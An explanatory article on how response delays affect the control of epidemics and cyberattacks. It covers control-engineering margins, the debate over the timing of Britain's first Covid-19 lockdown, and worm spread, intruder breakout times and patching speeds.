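An epidemic shrinks when R, the current reproduction number, is below one. Kris Parag of Imperial College London thinks that even a value of 0.5 can give a misleading impression of safety, because R, like R₀, contains nothing about timing. In a 2024 paper in Physical Review X, he proposed two other measures from control engineering. Parlangeli explains them plainly in *Treating Epidemics as Feedback Loops*.

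The gain margin is the factor by which infections would have to change to bring the epidemic to the border between growth and decline. An epidemic with a gain margin of 2 stays under control unless something, such as a new variant or the end of a mask rule, doubles infections. An epidemic that is out of control has a margin below 1, and a margin of 0.5 means the government must halve infections.

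The delay margin is the longest lag that control measures can have before the epidemic becomes uncontrollable. With a delay margin of seven days, measures work only if they take effect within a week.

Both margins are needed because control measures change the timing of infections as well as their number. For example, a patient who isolates on his third day of illness infects nobody afterwards, so all the infections he causes happen early. This shortens the average gap between one infection and the next. Each patient infects fewer people, but those people start infecting others sooner, so a late response has less time to catch them.

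Parag simulated an epidemic with an R of 4 under measures that cut infections to an eighth, which lowers R to 0.5. In one version, the epidemic remained under control with any delay. In another, the measures also changed the timing, and the delay margin fell to about 4.2 days. When he applied those measures 3.5 days late, infections swung up and down and nearly escaped control. Both versions had the same R and the same gain margin, so an official who looked only at R could not have told them apart.

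Some of the controlled epidemics in Parag's calculations have a delay margin of only 7 to 14 days. The lag in early COVID-19 data was about nine days, which falls within that range. This suggests that a government could lose control of an epidemic without relaxing any rules. If it closed testing centres because cases were low, results would take longer to arrive. The total lag could then exceed the margin, and an epidemic with an R below one would start to grow again.

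Undetected cases shrink the margins further. With an R of 5, officials who act only on detected cases must detect more than 80 per cent of infections, or the undetected ones will sustain the epidemic on their own. Parag told Parlangeli that control measures work only if the untargeted part of the population doesn't do too much damage to the whole. If it does, the government has to use measures that affect everyone, such as a lockdown.

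The margins assume exponential growth, so they apply only to the early period of an epidemic, and they ignore chance, which matters when there are only a few patients. They cover measures that work continuously, such as quarantine, but not those that a government switches on suddenly, so they can't be used to judge a lockdown. They concern steering an epidemic far more than suppressing it. The mathematician Alfio Quarteroni praised the work but said he would welcome a test of it on a real epidemic. Until somebody does this, the 7 to 14 days are better evidence that such fragile epidemics are possible than that any particular country has had one.

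### Can prediction make up for delay?

But if officials know that their figures are nine days old, they can work out what has happened since. For centuries, sailors similarly calculated a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading.

In *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays*, Molnár, Singletary and colleagues (2020) propose that governments set restrictions according to a calculated number of current infections. They fitted a standard epidemic model to American data from March to August 2020 and found that confirmed cases lagged 11 days behind infections. In the middle of March, the number of infected people had grown from a few thousand to more than a hundred thousand within 11 days, so a government relying on confirmed cases would have prepared for a much smaller epidemic. The model calculates current infections from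 the old figures and the restrictions imposed since then.

Such a policy can work very well when current figures are accurate. In one simulation, it began on 1 June 2020 and kept infections below a limit of 200,000 while gradually lifting all restrictions. In reality, the United States had a second wave that summer. The simulation left out the delay, so it shows how much accurate predictions would help but doesn't test whether they are achievable.

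A prediction magnifies errors in its inputs. If infections double every three days, they grow about 13-fold in 11 days. A forecaster who estimates the doubling time at two and a half days will expect 21-fold growth. One who estimates it at six days, as much of the early published research on COVID-19 suggested, will expect less than fourfold growth and will think there are fewer than a third as many infections as there are. Molnár and colleagues analyse how much prediction errors affect safety.

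Pates and colleagues' theorem supports the same conclusion. It applies to every strategy whose feedback loop contains the delay, however sophisticated the calculation. Prediction can remove the mistakes that come from treating old figures as new, but not the effect of events during the delay that nobody has observed yet, such as a party where one guest infected thirty others.

Some of this uncertainty remains even when the disease is perfectly understood. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2016), in *Detecting Presymptomatic Infection Is Necessary to Forecast Major Epidemics*, simulated the first days of Ebola outbreaks with a model that other researchers had fitted to an outbreak in Uganda in 2000. They stopped each simulation at the fourth death and estimated the chance of a major epidemic from the recorded symptoms and deaths. They assumed that all symptomatic cases were recorded and that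 the properties of the disease were known exactly, but the number of people who were infected and not yet ill was unknown. When the estimated chance of a major epidemic was between 50 and 60 per cent, the true chance could be anywhere from 23 to 83 per cent, and in 13 per cent of those outbreaks it was at one of these two extremes.

Tests that find the virus in people without symptoms would have helped him, but better statistics wouldn't have. Health workers who test people at random have to test a large part of the population before the forecasts improve much. Tracing the contacts of known patients is a cheaper way to find the people worth testing.

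Officials could instead base their response on a more reliable number, such as how many patients are in intensive care. Hospitals count these patients carefully, whereas the number of new infections depends on who gets tested. But Galante, Ravazzi and colleagues (2022), in *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic*, point out that patients reach intensive care long after they catch the disease, and this extra delay can make the response unstable. Infection figures come sooner, but they are so noisy that relying on them can make the response unstable too. Officials can use the infection figures to raise an alarm and the hospital figures to check it, but neither gives them an accurate count of today's infections.

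### Control in practice

Whether an outbreak is controllable also depends on what people mean by control. The review by Thompson and colleagues lists three possible aims. The most ambitious is to end all transmission in an area, as New Zealand tried to do with COVID-19. A less ambitious aim is to keep R below one, as Britain did with mpox in 2022 and 2023 because it thought elimination impossible in that time. The third is only to keep severe cases at a number the health service can manage. Only the third can require a government to keep adjusting its response indefinitely, so a long delay does the most lasting harm under that aim.

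A disease can change while the government is still learning about it. The Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus spread more easily than earlier ones, caused a surge of cases in Britain and forced the government to impose stricter measures. After such a change, a response that was just fast enough may be too slow. The place and season of an outbreak also matter. Diseases tend to spread faster in cities, but doctors there may also diagnose them sooner. A new disease can go unnoticed for longer when many people have a similar illness.

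People must also follow the measures, and their willingness depends partly on what they stand to lose. Someone who loses wages in quarantine has a good reason to avoid getting tested. In the mpox epidemic, stigma hindered the response. The delay ends only when the patient stops meeting others, so a government that pays people to stay at home, or explains itself well enough for them to trust it, may shorten the delay more than a faster laboratory would.

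Rapid antigen tests usually give results sooner than laboratory tests, but they miss more infections. In the tracing model of Pates and colleagues, the faster test can still control an outbreak better. If a slow, accurate test allows tracers to isolate 80 per cent of cases after two days, each patient infects an average of 1.03 others and the outbreak grows. If a rapid test allows them to isolate only 75 per cent of cases, but after half a day, the average falls to 0.86 and the outbreak shrinks.

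The number of tracers also limits control. Thompson and colleagues note that isolation and tracing may contain an outbreak while it is small but become hopeless once cases exceed the capacity to test and trace. Pates and colleagues show why this change is abrupt. In their example disease, the number of infectious people grows by about 20 per cent a day without intervention. A tracing team that can handle 1,000 cases at once, at an average of two and a half days each, can isolate 400 people a day. The disease adds about that many a day when 2,000 people are infectious. Below that number, the tracers can shrink the outbreak, but above it the outbreak keeps growing even though they are working as hard as before.

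The tracers have ample capacity if they begin when 1,000 people are infectious, but if they begin four days later, when about 2,200 are infectious, they are already too late. They may not realise it, because the outbreak grows by only about 45 people on their first day, which looks like success. Two weeks later about 5,700 people are infectious, and only a measure that affects everyone, or many more tracers, can bring the number down.

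## What did each week of delay cost in early COVID-19?

On 23 March 2020, the British government announced its first national lockdown, which ordered people to stay at home. The independent UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in November 2025 that the order should have come a week earlier. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, the inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, estimated that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48 per cent, or about 23,000.

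This number is surprisingly low compared with what simple doubling would predict, though critics of the Inquiry consider it far too high. If infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them about fivefold, so a lockdown one week earlier should have prevented four-fifths of the deaths, or nearly 39,000. A cut of 48 per cent means that the extra week multiplied deaths by only 1.9, equivalent to infections doubling every 7.4 days.

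### How the modellers got 23,000

The number comes from a model built at Imperial College London and described in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). The model divides the people of each English health region into those who can still catch the virus, those who have caught it but aren't yet infectious, those who are infectious, and those who have recovered. Simulated people move from one group to the next, partly at random, and the model treats age groups, care homes and hospital wards separately.

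The simulated virus spreads according to a transmission rate that changes over time. Nobody can observe this rate directly, so the researchers looked for values that reproduced the recorded deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibodies in donated blood. They made the rate follow straight lines whose slope could change only on the dates of important policy changes. Once the model matched the real epidemic, they moved those dates and ran it again.

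The model gave 48,600 deaths by 1 July with the real dates and 25,600 with the lockdown a week earlier, a difference of 23,000. The 95 per cent credible interval for the second figure was 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier lockdown could have prevented anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths, even if the model's assumptions were right.

Knock and colleagues also simulated a lockdown one week later and estimated 132,800 deaths (91,900 to 180,700). That further week of delay would have added about 84,000 deaths, over three times as many as an earlier lockdown would have prevented. Each week of delay adds more harm than the last when a harm grows exponentially, but if each week had multiplied deaths by a constant factor of 1.9, the later lockdown would have added only about 44,000. Locking down a week later would have raised deaths by 117 per cent in London and by 248 per cent in the North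 East and Yorkshire, where the epidemic was less advanced, though these regional figures are very uncertain.

The executive summary of the Inquiry's report stated that modelling had "established" the saving. In February 2026, GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reported that the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson had objected that the Inquiry was presenting speculative modelling as historical fact. The Office for Statistics Regulation raised a similar objection that month in a letter to the Inquiry, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, warning that the wording could mislead the public about how certain the finding was. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, but said that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence and still stood.

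The regulator's letter also corrected the executive summary, which had attributed the 23,000 to an earlier mandatory lockdown alone. On 16 March, a week before the lockdown, the government had advised people to avoid social contact and had asked whole households to isolate if one member fell ill. Neil Ferguson, one of the paper's authors, confirmed to the regulator that the researchers had moved both measures a week earlier in the model, the advice to 9 March and the lockdown to 16 March.

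### Other estimates of a week's delay

Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, estimated a much larger benefit from introducing the same two measures earlier. They wanted to avoid assumptions about how the disease spreads, so they worked directly from confirmed cases, mostly hospital patients. Cases first grew by about 21 per cent a day, then by 6 per cent, and finally fell by about 4 per cent a day. They attributed the first change to the advice and the second to the lockdown, then simulated the epidemic 100,000 times with both changes a week earlier.

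Confirmed cases up to 1 June would have fallen by 74 per cent, from about 158,000 to 41,000. This 3.9-fold reduction is close to the growth in one week at 21 per cent a day. If the same share of confirmed cases had died, there would have been about 34,000 fewer deaths. The paper describes its estimate for deaths as less certain than the one for cases, partly because many people died in care homes, where the measures probably worked less well.

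In an early version of their study, Pei, Kandula and Shaman modelled the epidemic in US counties. They estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented 54 per cent of reported American deaths up to 3 May, and acting two weeks earlier would have prevented 89 per cent.

| Study | Deaths counted | Cut from acting a week earlier | Growth in a week that this implies | Equivalent doubling time |
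|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock and colleagues | England, to 1 July | 47% | 1.9-fold | 7.6 days |
| Pei, Kandula and Shaman | United States, to 3 May | 54% | 2.2-fold | 6.2 days |
| Arnold and colleagues | England, to 1 June | 74% | 3.9-fold | 3.6 days |

In the American study, acting two weeks earlier instead of one would have reduced deaths by a further factor of about 4.2, nearly twice the factor for the first week. With steady growth the two factors would have been equal, as they were in the English simulation by Arnold and colleagues. Perhaps the virus was spreading more slowly in the later of the two weeks because Americans were already becoming more careful.

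### Why the factor was 1.9 and not five

Part of the answer is that infections were probably doubling more slowly than every three days. *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) retrospectively put the doubling time in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days. At that rate, a week's delay would multiply infections by 3.2 to 3.7, which is close to the factor that Arnold and colleagues found but still well above 1.9.

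The advice of 16 March doesn't seem to explain the rest. Arnold and colleagues estimated that it slowed growth to 6 per cent a day, or only 1.5-fold in a week. With their growth rates, imposing the lockdown on 16 March in place of the advice would have prevented one week of this slow growth and made the wave about 40 per cent smaller. That is fairly close to the Inquiry's 48 per cent, but the similarity seems to be a coincidence. Knock and colleagues moved the advice too, so their model also removed a week of the fast growth that came before it.

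Care homes may explain more of the gap. They accounted for about 28 per cent of COVID-19 deaths in England by 1 August, and transmission inside them kept rising during the lockdown while it fell outside. Knock and colleagues also estimated that halving contact between residents and the public would have made little difference to care home deaths, because an outbreak was very hard to stop once it had started. If an earlier lockdown had saved nobody in care homes but had cut other deaths by the factor of 3.2 to 3.7 that Ferguson's doubling times imply, total deaths would have fallen by 49 to 53 per cent, close to the Inquiry's figure. Assuming that nobody in care homes would have been saved is too pessimistic, since fewer infections outside would probably have meant fewer outbreaks inside. But the calculation shows how an earlier lockdown could have reduced total deaths only modestly even if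 the epidemic was growing fast in the general population.

London gives another reason to doubt the largest estimates. Its epidemic began about two weeks before most of the country's, so it was further along when lockdown began. Infections growing at 21 per cent a day would multiply 14-fold in two weeks. But London had only 96 deaths per 100,000 people in the first wave, against 86 nationally. Infected Londoners were less likely to die, partly because they were younger on average. After adjusting for this, London appears to have had about 1.8 times as many infections per head. The difference may have been this small because outbreaks elsewhere started later and grew faster, or because Londoners began to avoid each other sooner.

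Private caution is difficult to model because it depends partly on the epidemic itself. People who read about hundreds of deaths stay at home without an order. If the government had acted a week earlier, there would have been fewer deaths to frighten them, and some might have followed the advice less carefully. In the model used by Knock and colleagues, the whole fall in transmission moves with the dates of the measures, which could overstate how many deaths earlier action would have prevented.

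In *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a model of the epidemic on the island of Ireland, starting the first lockdown one or two weeks earlier substantially reduced hospital admissions over the next 50 days in most simulations. The effect of starting the second lockdown a week earlier was inconclusive. People had already been reducing their contacts before that lockdown began.

### When did Britain know enough to act?

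Most of the dates below come from Knock and colleagues, evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*.

| Date in 2020 | What people learned | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| About 8 January | Reports from Wuhan alarm the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse | |
| February | Signs accumulate that the virus is spreading worldwide | Little; Hallett calls it "a lost month" |
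| 5 March | First COVID-19 death in England | |
| 10 March | Ferguson sends an adviser in Downing Street a paper on when to act | |
| 12–13 March | It becomes clear that there are several times more cases than officials had estimated | Tells people with symptoms to isolate |
| 16 March | | Advises everyone to avoid social contact |
| 23 March | Government scientists shorten their estimate of the doubling time to about three days | Announces the lockdown |

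Woolhouse raised the alarm 75 days before the lockdown. If detection ended only on 13 March, when it became clear that the epidemic could overwhelm the health service, 65 of those days were detection time and the last ten were decision time. But Britain could also learn about the virus from abroad, and Hallett thought the warning signs were there once scientific advisers knew that China had many more serious cases than it was reporting and that the virus had spread to other countries. If detection ended at that point, most of the delay was decision time.

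Slow detection within Britain still did a great deal of damage. The country had little testing capacity, so officials could not see how far the virus had spread. Scientists also underestimated how fast it was spreading, which made waiting seem safer than it was.

Some of the delay was deliberate. According to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, Hallett found that scientists had at first advised delaying restrictions until the epidemic was nearer its peak, so that enough people would become immune. The government abandoned this approach once the new figures showed that hospitals might not cope.

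By then, officials had seen estimates of how many people could die. According to a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Ferguson's colleague Steven Riley sent him three scenarios in early March. With no measures, 464,000 people in the UK would die. If caution and some restrictions cut transmission by a quarter, 339,000 would die. If the government contained the outbreak immediately and kept it contained, 148 would die, but the country's weak testing and tracing system made immediate containment doubtful. Riley also assumed that each patient would infect 2.1 others at first, whereas Knock and colleagues later estimated 2.8. At an Inquiry hearing, counsel said that Ferguson had been extremely keen for the Prime Minister to see the paper he sent on 10 March.

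Decision time was a larger part of the problem that autumn, and ministers had far less excuse for delay than in March, because testing was much better and the government had ample warning of a second wave. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and it introduced a two-week lockdown on 23 October. In Northern Ireland, ministers let restrictions lapse for one week, and Hallett reports that this coincided with a 25 per cent increase in cases. The virus was spreading more slowly than in March, so a week of delay did proportionally less harm.

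### Could Britain have avoided the lockdown?

Hallett thinks a lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary, if the advice of 16 March had come earlier. The government would then have had time to see whether the advice was working. Ministers announced the lockdown seven days after the advice. Recorded cases lagged by nine days, so nobody could yet have known from them whether the advice was enough.

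Ministers did have reports of people ignoring it. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* quotes a complaint from the weekend before the lockdown that London's shopping areas were busy and too many people were still on public transport. This might have described a minority or a failing policy, and waiting another week to find out would have been dangerous. Hallett concluded that by then the UK's governments had no choice but to lock down, though she blamed their earlier inaction for this.

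An earlier start could also have shortened the lockdown. Arnold and colleagues estimated that cases would have fallen to their actual 1 June level after 35 days of lockdown instead of 69. Cases doubled in less than four days before the measures but took about 17 days to halve under lockdown, so one week of unchecked growth took about five weeks of lockdown to undo.

Many witnesses at the Inquiry agreed that the government had acted too late. Most thought the lockdown should have come a week earlier, while the former health secretary Matt Hancock said three weeks, according to allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided*, an article by one of the witnesses. That witness thought the government could have avoided a lockdown altogether, and was surprised by how little the hearings covered ways of controlling the virus without one.

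### Did infections fall before the lockdown?

The statistician Simon Wood argues in The Spectator that infections in England were already falling when each of the three national lockdowns began. If he is right about the first, something else had already started to bring infections down, so an earlier lockdown might have saved far fewer than 23,000 lives.

His case relies on working backwards from deaths, which officials record more reliably than infections. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, note that deaths, intensive care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April, earlier than policymakers expected. If fatal infections took three weeks to kill on average, a 10 April peak in deaths would suggest that infections peaked around 20 March, three days before the government announced the lockdown. If they took 17 days, infections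 would have peaked on 24 March, the first full day of lockdown. Because the result is so sensitive to the delay, and the delay varies widely between patients, a careful reconstruction has to use the whole distribution of delays, not just the average.

Wood and Ernst Wit reworked the Imperial College model and again found that infections had fallen before the first two lockdowns. Their criticism of its assumptions has some merit, because a model that lets transmission change direction only on the dates of government measures will tend to show changes on those dates. Knock and colleagues reply that other British studies also found that only national lockdowns consistently brought the reproduction number below one.

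The case figures are more favourable to Knock and colleagues. In Arnold and colleagues' analysis, confirmed cases stopped growing between 3 and 7 April. Subtracting the nine-day lag puts the turning point in infections between 25 and 29 March, just after the lockdown began. But the same subtraction moves the earlier slowdown in cases, seen between 20 and 23 March, to 11 to 14 March, before the advice of 16 March. People may already have become more cautious on their own, or the instruction to isolate with symptoms may have worked better than it seemed. Confirmed cases also depend on how many people hospitals test, so they can't settle the dispute either.

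If Wood is right that isolation, advice and private caution were enough to make infections fall, the lockdown order achieved less than the Inquiry believes, and imposing it a week earlier while changing nothing else would have saved fewer people. But the timing of those milder measures would still have mattered. If infections were doubling every four days until people changed their behaviour, a week's delay in that change more than tripled later infections. Wood's argument therefore undermines the estimate Hallett quotes but supports her suggestion that earlier advice might have made a lockdown unnecessary.

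Even if the lockdown was unnecessary in hindsight, it could still have been a sensible precaution on 23 March, because ministers didn't yet have the death data from which Wood later reconstructed infections.

### Were lockdowns worth their cost?

Other critics doubt that lockdowns saved many lives anywhere. Writing in UnHerd (2025), the economist David Paton cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) that found lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 per cent on average. He thinks this makes it absurd to claim that one extra week of lockdown could have prevented almost half of the deaths in England. He also cites a study in Health Economics that found countries that locked down earlier did not have lower excess deaths (deaths above the number normally expected).

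An average effect of 3 per cent doesn't contradict the claim that delay did great harm as directly as Paton suggests. A lockdown adds little if it begins after most people are already staying at home or after most of the infections have happened. An average that includes such cases is a poor guide to what a government could have gained by acting a week earlier, before behaviour had changed. The low average is still evidence against crediting the whole fall in transmission to legal compulsion, as people often do when they quote the 23,000 figure.

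The Health Economics result is a more serious challenge because it concerns timing. But a government that sees its hospitals filling may act sooner than one with few cases, so early action can go together with a severe epidemic. The date is also a poor guide to the stage of the epidemic. The lockdown on 23 March, for example, came later in London's epidemic than in the North East's. If researchers comparing countries can't correct for these differences, they may miss a real benefit of acting early.

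Paton also points to Sweden, which relied on some voluntary measures instead of lockdowns. Imperial College modellers had predicted an unprecedented loss of life there, but Sweden had one of the lowest rates of excess mortality in western Europe. This is good evidence that a country can sometimes control an epidemic without ordering everyone to stay at home. It's weaker evidence about delay, because Swedes also changed their behaviour, and their epidemic would presumably have been worse if they had changed it later.

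Paton's remaining objection is that the Inquiry never weighed the harms of lockdown against its benefits. Those harms were large. Hallett herself writes that the lockdowns delayed the diagnosis and treatment of other illnesses, damaged mental health, worsened inequalities and brought ordinary childhood to a halt. Paton quotes the Canadian economist Douglas Allen, who calls lockdown one of the "greatest peacetime policy failures in modern history".

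If Allen is right, Britain should not have locked down at all, but locking down on 16 March might still have been better than on 23 March, because the harm a lockdown does depends on how long it lasts. Arnold and colleagues estimate that starting a week earlier could have saved lives and shortened the time spent in lockdown by 34 days. Someone who considers lockdowns a disaster has a particularly strong reason to want milder measures early, while they might still be enough. The case for early action would be much weaker if governments had to impose severe restrictions every time a threatening disease appeared abroad, since many of those diseases would never have caused an epidemic at home.

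The number 23,000 also covers only the first wave. An earlier lockdown would have left more people without immunity, and Knock and colleagues warn that the second wave could have been larger unless the government had also acted earlier in the autumn. About 227,000 people in the UK had died of COVID-19 by the time the pandemic was declared over in 2023, and the BBC notes that the Inquiry does not claim an earlier lockdown would have reduced that total. But Britain began vaccinating people in December 2020, so anyone who avoided infection until then because of an earlier response would have had a much better chance of surviving it.

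## Can defenders respond faster than a cyberattack spreads?

People can respond in time to some cyberattacks but not others. The estimates for England and the United States imply that a week's delay in March 2020 multiplied COVID-19 cases or deaths two- to fourfold. The number of computers infected by Slammer, a worm that began to spread on 25 January 2003, quadrupled in 17 seconds, which was too fast for people to coordinate a response. Most cyberattacks are slower than Slammer. An intruder may spend hours or months moving through one company's network, and a flaw in a program may stay open for weeks after the maker publishes a fix.

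### Worms

The Slammer worm attacked machines running Microsoft's database software, and the number infected doubled every 8.5 seconds at first (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, 2003). Growth slowed after about three minutes because the worm's traffic clogged the networks, but it still reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Moore, Paxson and colleagues counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half-hour, which they consider a minimum (*Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003).

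Within an hour, many sites were blocking the Slammer worm's traffic, a quick response by ordinary standards. Blocking it was unusually easy because the traffic was simple to recognise and used a channel that carried little else. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the blocking began long after Slammer had infected almost every machine it could.

Slammer's traffic alone disabled cash machines and led to cancelled flights, even though the worm contained no instructions to destroy or steal anything. Moore and colleagues thought a quieter worm could have been worse. If Slammer had stopped spreading after ten minutes, people might have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and the worm's author would have had about 75,000 machines ready for later use.

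Automatic defences can react sooner, but they have to be very fast and deployed almost everywhere. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated two defences against a worm like Code Red, which had infected almost 360,000 machines in July 2001. The first blocks the address of each infected machine. It contained the worm only if it cut off each machine within 20 minutes, before that machine was likely to have infected another. The second recognises the worm's code and blocks it wherever it comes from. It could take up to two hours and still contain the worm, because a single detection can protect everyone.

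In these simulations, each infected machine tried ten addresses a second. Against a worm that tried 1,000, defenders using even the better defence had to detect the worm, warn every network and switch on the filters within two minutes. The model's growth equation gives such a worm a doubling time of about eight seconds, almost the same as Slammer's.

These times assume that every machine has the defence. Moore and colleagues also simulated filters at only the 100 best-connected networks, which covered about 99 per cent of the routes between vulnerable machines. Even if the filters reacted in less than a second, a worm trying 100 addresses a second could still infect 18 per cent of the vulnerable machines within a day by spreading along the unfiltered routes. The simulations use the Internet of 2001 and worms that pick their targets at random, so the exact percentages won't hold today.

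Slower worms don't necessarily give people enough time either. Code Red doubled every 37 minutes, so defenders who noticed it at a hundredth of its final size would have had about four hours to respond. It took sixteen days for most owners of vulnerable computers to fix the flaw the worm used, and thousands still hadn't done so after six weeks.

In July 2002, a researcher found the flaw that Slammer later exploited. Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public, so owners of vulnerable computers had months to install it before the worm appeared. Slammer spread so fast that human effort could have made much difference only during those months.

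The NotPetya worm broke out in Ukraine in June 2017 and spread to companies around the world. The damage lasted long after the worm had stopped spreading. NotPetya looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but paying did not bring the files back. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of the shipping company Maersk, said in January 2018 that his staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that they recovered the records controlling access to the network only because a power cut in Ghana had happened to take one copy offline before the attack, so the worm couldn't reach it.

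### Intruders

A human intruder usually starts on one machine and has to reach others before he can do much damage. The time between breaking in and moving to a second machine is called the breakout time. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes. Its figures imply that the average was about 48 minutes the year before. The fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds. In another case, data theft began within four minutes of the break-in.

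Victims usually notice an intruder much later. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for its clients, calls the time before anyone detects an intruder the dwell time. The median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Fourteen days is almost 700 times CrowdStrike's average breakout time.

The comparison understates defenders' chances. An intruder who has reached a second machine hasn't necessarily stolen or locked anything yet. A security team has about half an hour on average to confine the intruder to the first machine, but it may have days to protect the most valuable files. The two figures also come from different sets of cases. The companies that publish them both sell protection against intruders, which gives them a reason to publicise alarming numbers. Mandiant counts only the targeted attacks it investigated,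 and neither company can count break-ins that nobody has discovered.

A short dwell time doesn't always mean that defenders detected the attack quickly. In 44 per cent of the ransomware cases in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the attackers told the victim about the break-in. A ransom demand ends the dwell time, but by then the attacker has usually done the damage. If ransomware gangs started working twice as fast, the median dwell time could fall even if no defender had improved.

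Some criminals break into a network and then pass their access to a second gang. Mandiant reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first gang now often installs the second gang's tools during the break-in, and the second gang can use them whenever it likes. Defenders may still have hours between the hand-off and the second gang's attack, but they can't count on it, so Mandiant advises them to treat even minor alerts as urgent.

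People can sometimes respond fast enough. Schwartau's staff, with their nine-minute reaction time, would have caught an intruder who took the average 29 minutes to break out, but not the one who took 27 seconds. On a weekend with nobody on duty, they would have caught neither in time. Software that disconnects a suspicious machine without waiting for a person is the only plausible defence against the fastest intruders. It will make mistakes, but cutting off one employee's laptop for an hour does far less harm than closing a country's schools, so a company can tolerate many more false alarms than a government can.

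Spies leave defenders plenty of time to respond but are hard to notice. In 2025, the median espionage intrusion went undetected for 122 days. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives an attacker hidden access, lasted 393 days on average. Many companies keep activity records for only 90 days, so when they discover an intruder they may be unable to tell how he got in or what he took. Since reacting an hour faster wouldn't help, these companies need to keep records for longer and monitor devices such as routers, which ordinary security software often doesn't cover.

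Ransomware gangs have also learned to delete their victims' backups before locking the files, which makes the point of no return come earlier. A company with good backups can recover after the gang has locked everything, but once the last backup is gone, it must pay or rebuild. Mandiant therefore recommends keeping backups, like the copy Maersk had by accident, that an intruder who controls the main network can't alter.

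### Flaws waiting for repair

When a software maker publishes a repair, or patch, it also shows attackers where to look for the flaw. Users then have to install the patch before an attacker exploits the flaw.

Estimates of how much time defenders have vary greatly by source. Garrity (2026) analysed 495 flaws in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, all of which the security company VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The best-known source for repair times is Verizon's annual report on data breaches, whose figures appear in the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. Qualys, which sells patching software, supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. Abbasi (2026) describes these records in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

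| | Earlier | Later | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of publication | 29% (2025) | 23% (first half of 2026) | Garrity |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) | Garrity |
| Typical time to repair critical flaws fully | 32 days (previous report) | 43 days (2026 report) | Center for Internet Security |
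| Known exploited flaws still open 28 days after official listing | 27% (2024) | 35% (2025) | Abbasi |

Comparing only the 80 days with the 43 makes defenders look safer than they are, because attackers had already used almost a quarter of the exploited flaws by the day of publication. An organisation that repairs everything in 43 days is also still exposed to any attacker who starts in the first six weeks. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 per cent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). The 80-day median must come from a different set of attacks, because Rapid7's figure implies a median of less than a week. Mandiant's mean time to exploitation is even lower, at minus seven days (a week before the patch comes out), though a few flaws that spies used in secret for months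 could pull a mean down a long way.

Estimates of repair times differ just as much. Qualys found a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to fixing it, while Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to exploit, as Poireault reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026). Part of the reason may be that Qualys counts each affected machine separately. If a company has 1,000 affected machines and repairs 900 of them in nine days, its median is nine days or less, but an attacker can still get in through any of the other 100.

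Repairs slowed in 2025 even though organisations closed more cases than ever. Abbasi reports that the number of cases, counting each flaw on each machine, grew from 69 million to 527 million in four years, while the number still open after 28 days rose from 31 million to 184 million. Contact tracers face the same problem when an outbreak grows beyond the number of patients they can handle. Abbasi concludes that no amount of extra staff will close the gap and that companies need automatic repair, which Qualys sells. He may be right about the gap, but a faulty patch installed automatically can stop a hospital's or a factory's systems from working.

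In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told federal agencies to patch the riskiest flaws in as little as three days, according to ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026). When CISA analysed one agency's systems, only 1 per cent of the flaws fell into this category, and most of the rest could wait for the next upgrade. A human team can meet a three-day deadline for that few. But CISA also warned that installing a patch generally doesn't evict an intruder who is already inside, so agencies have to look for intruders too. They can't avoid this when attackers exploit a flaw before it is published. No patch can come in time for such a flaw, so the damage depends on the precautions defenders took beforehand, such as limiting how many machines an outsider could reach.

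### What AI has changed

AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws. By February 2026, the AI company Anthropic had reported more than 500 serious flaws that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found in open-source software, according to Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026). Around the same time, the security company AISLE found twelve unknown flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, one of which dated from 1998. If defenders repair a flaw like that before any attacker finds it, they prevent the attack instead of having to outpace it.

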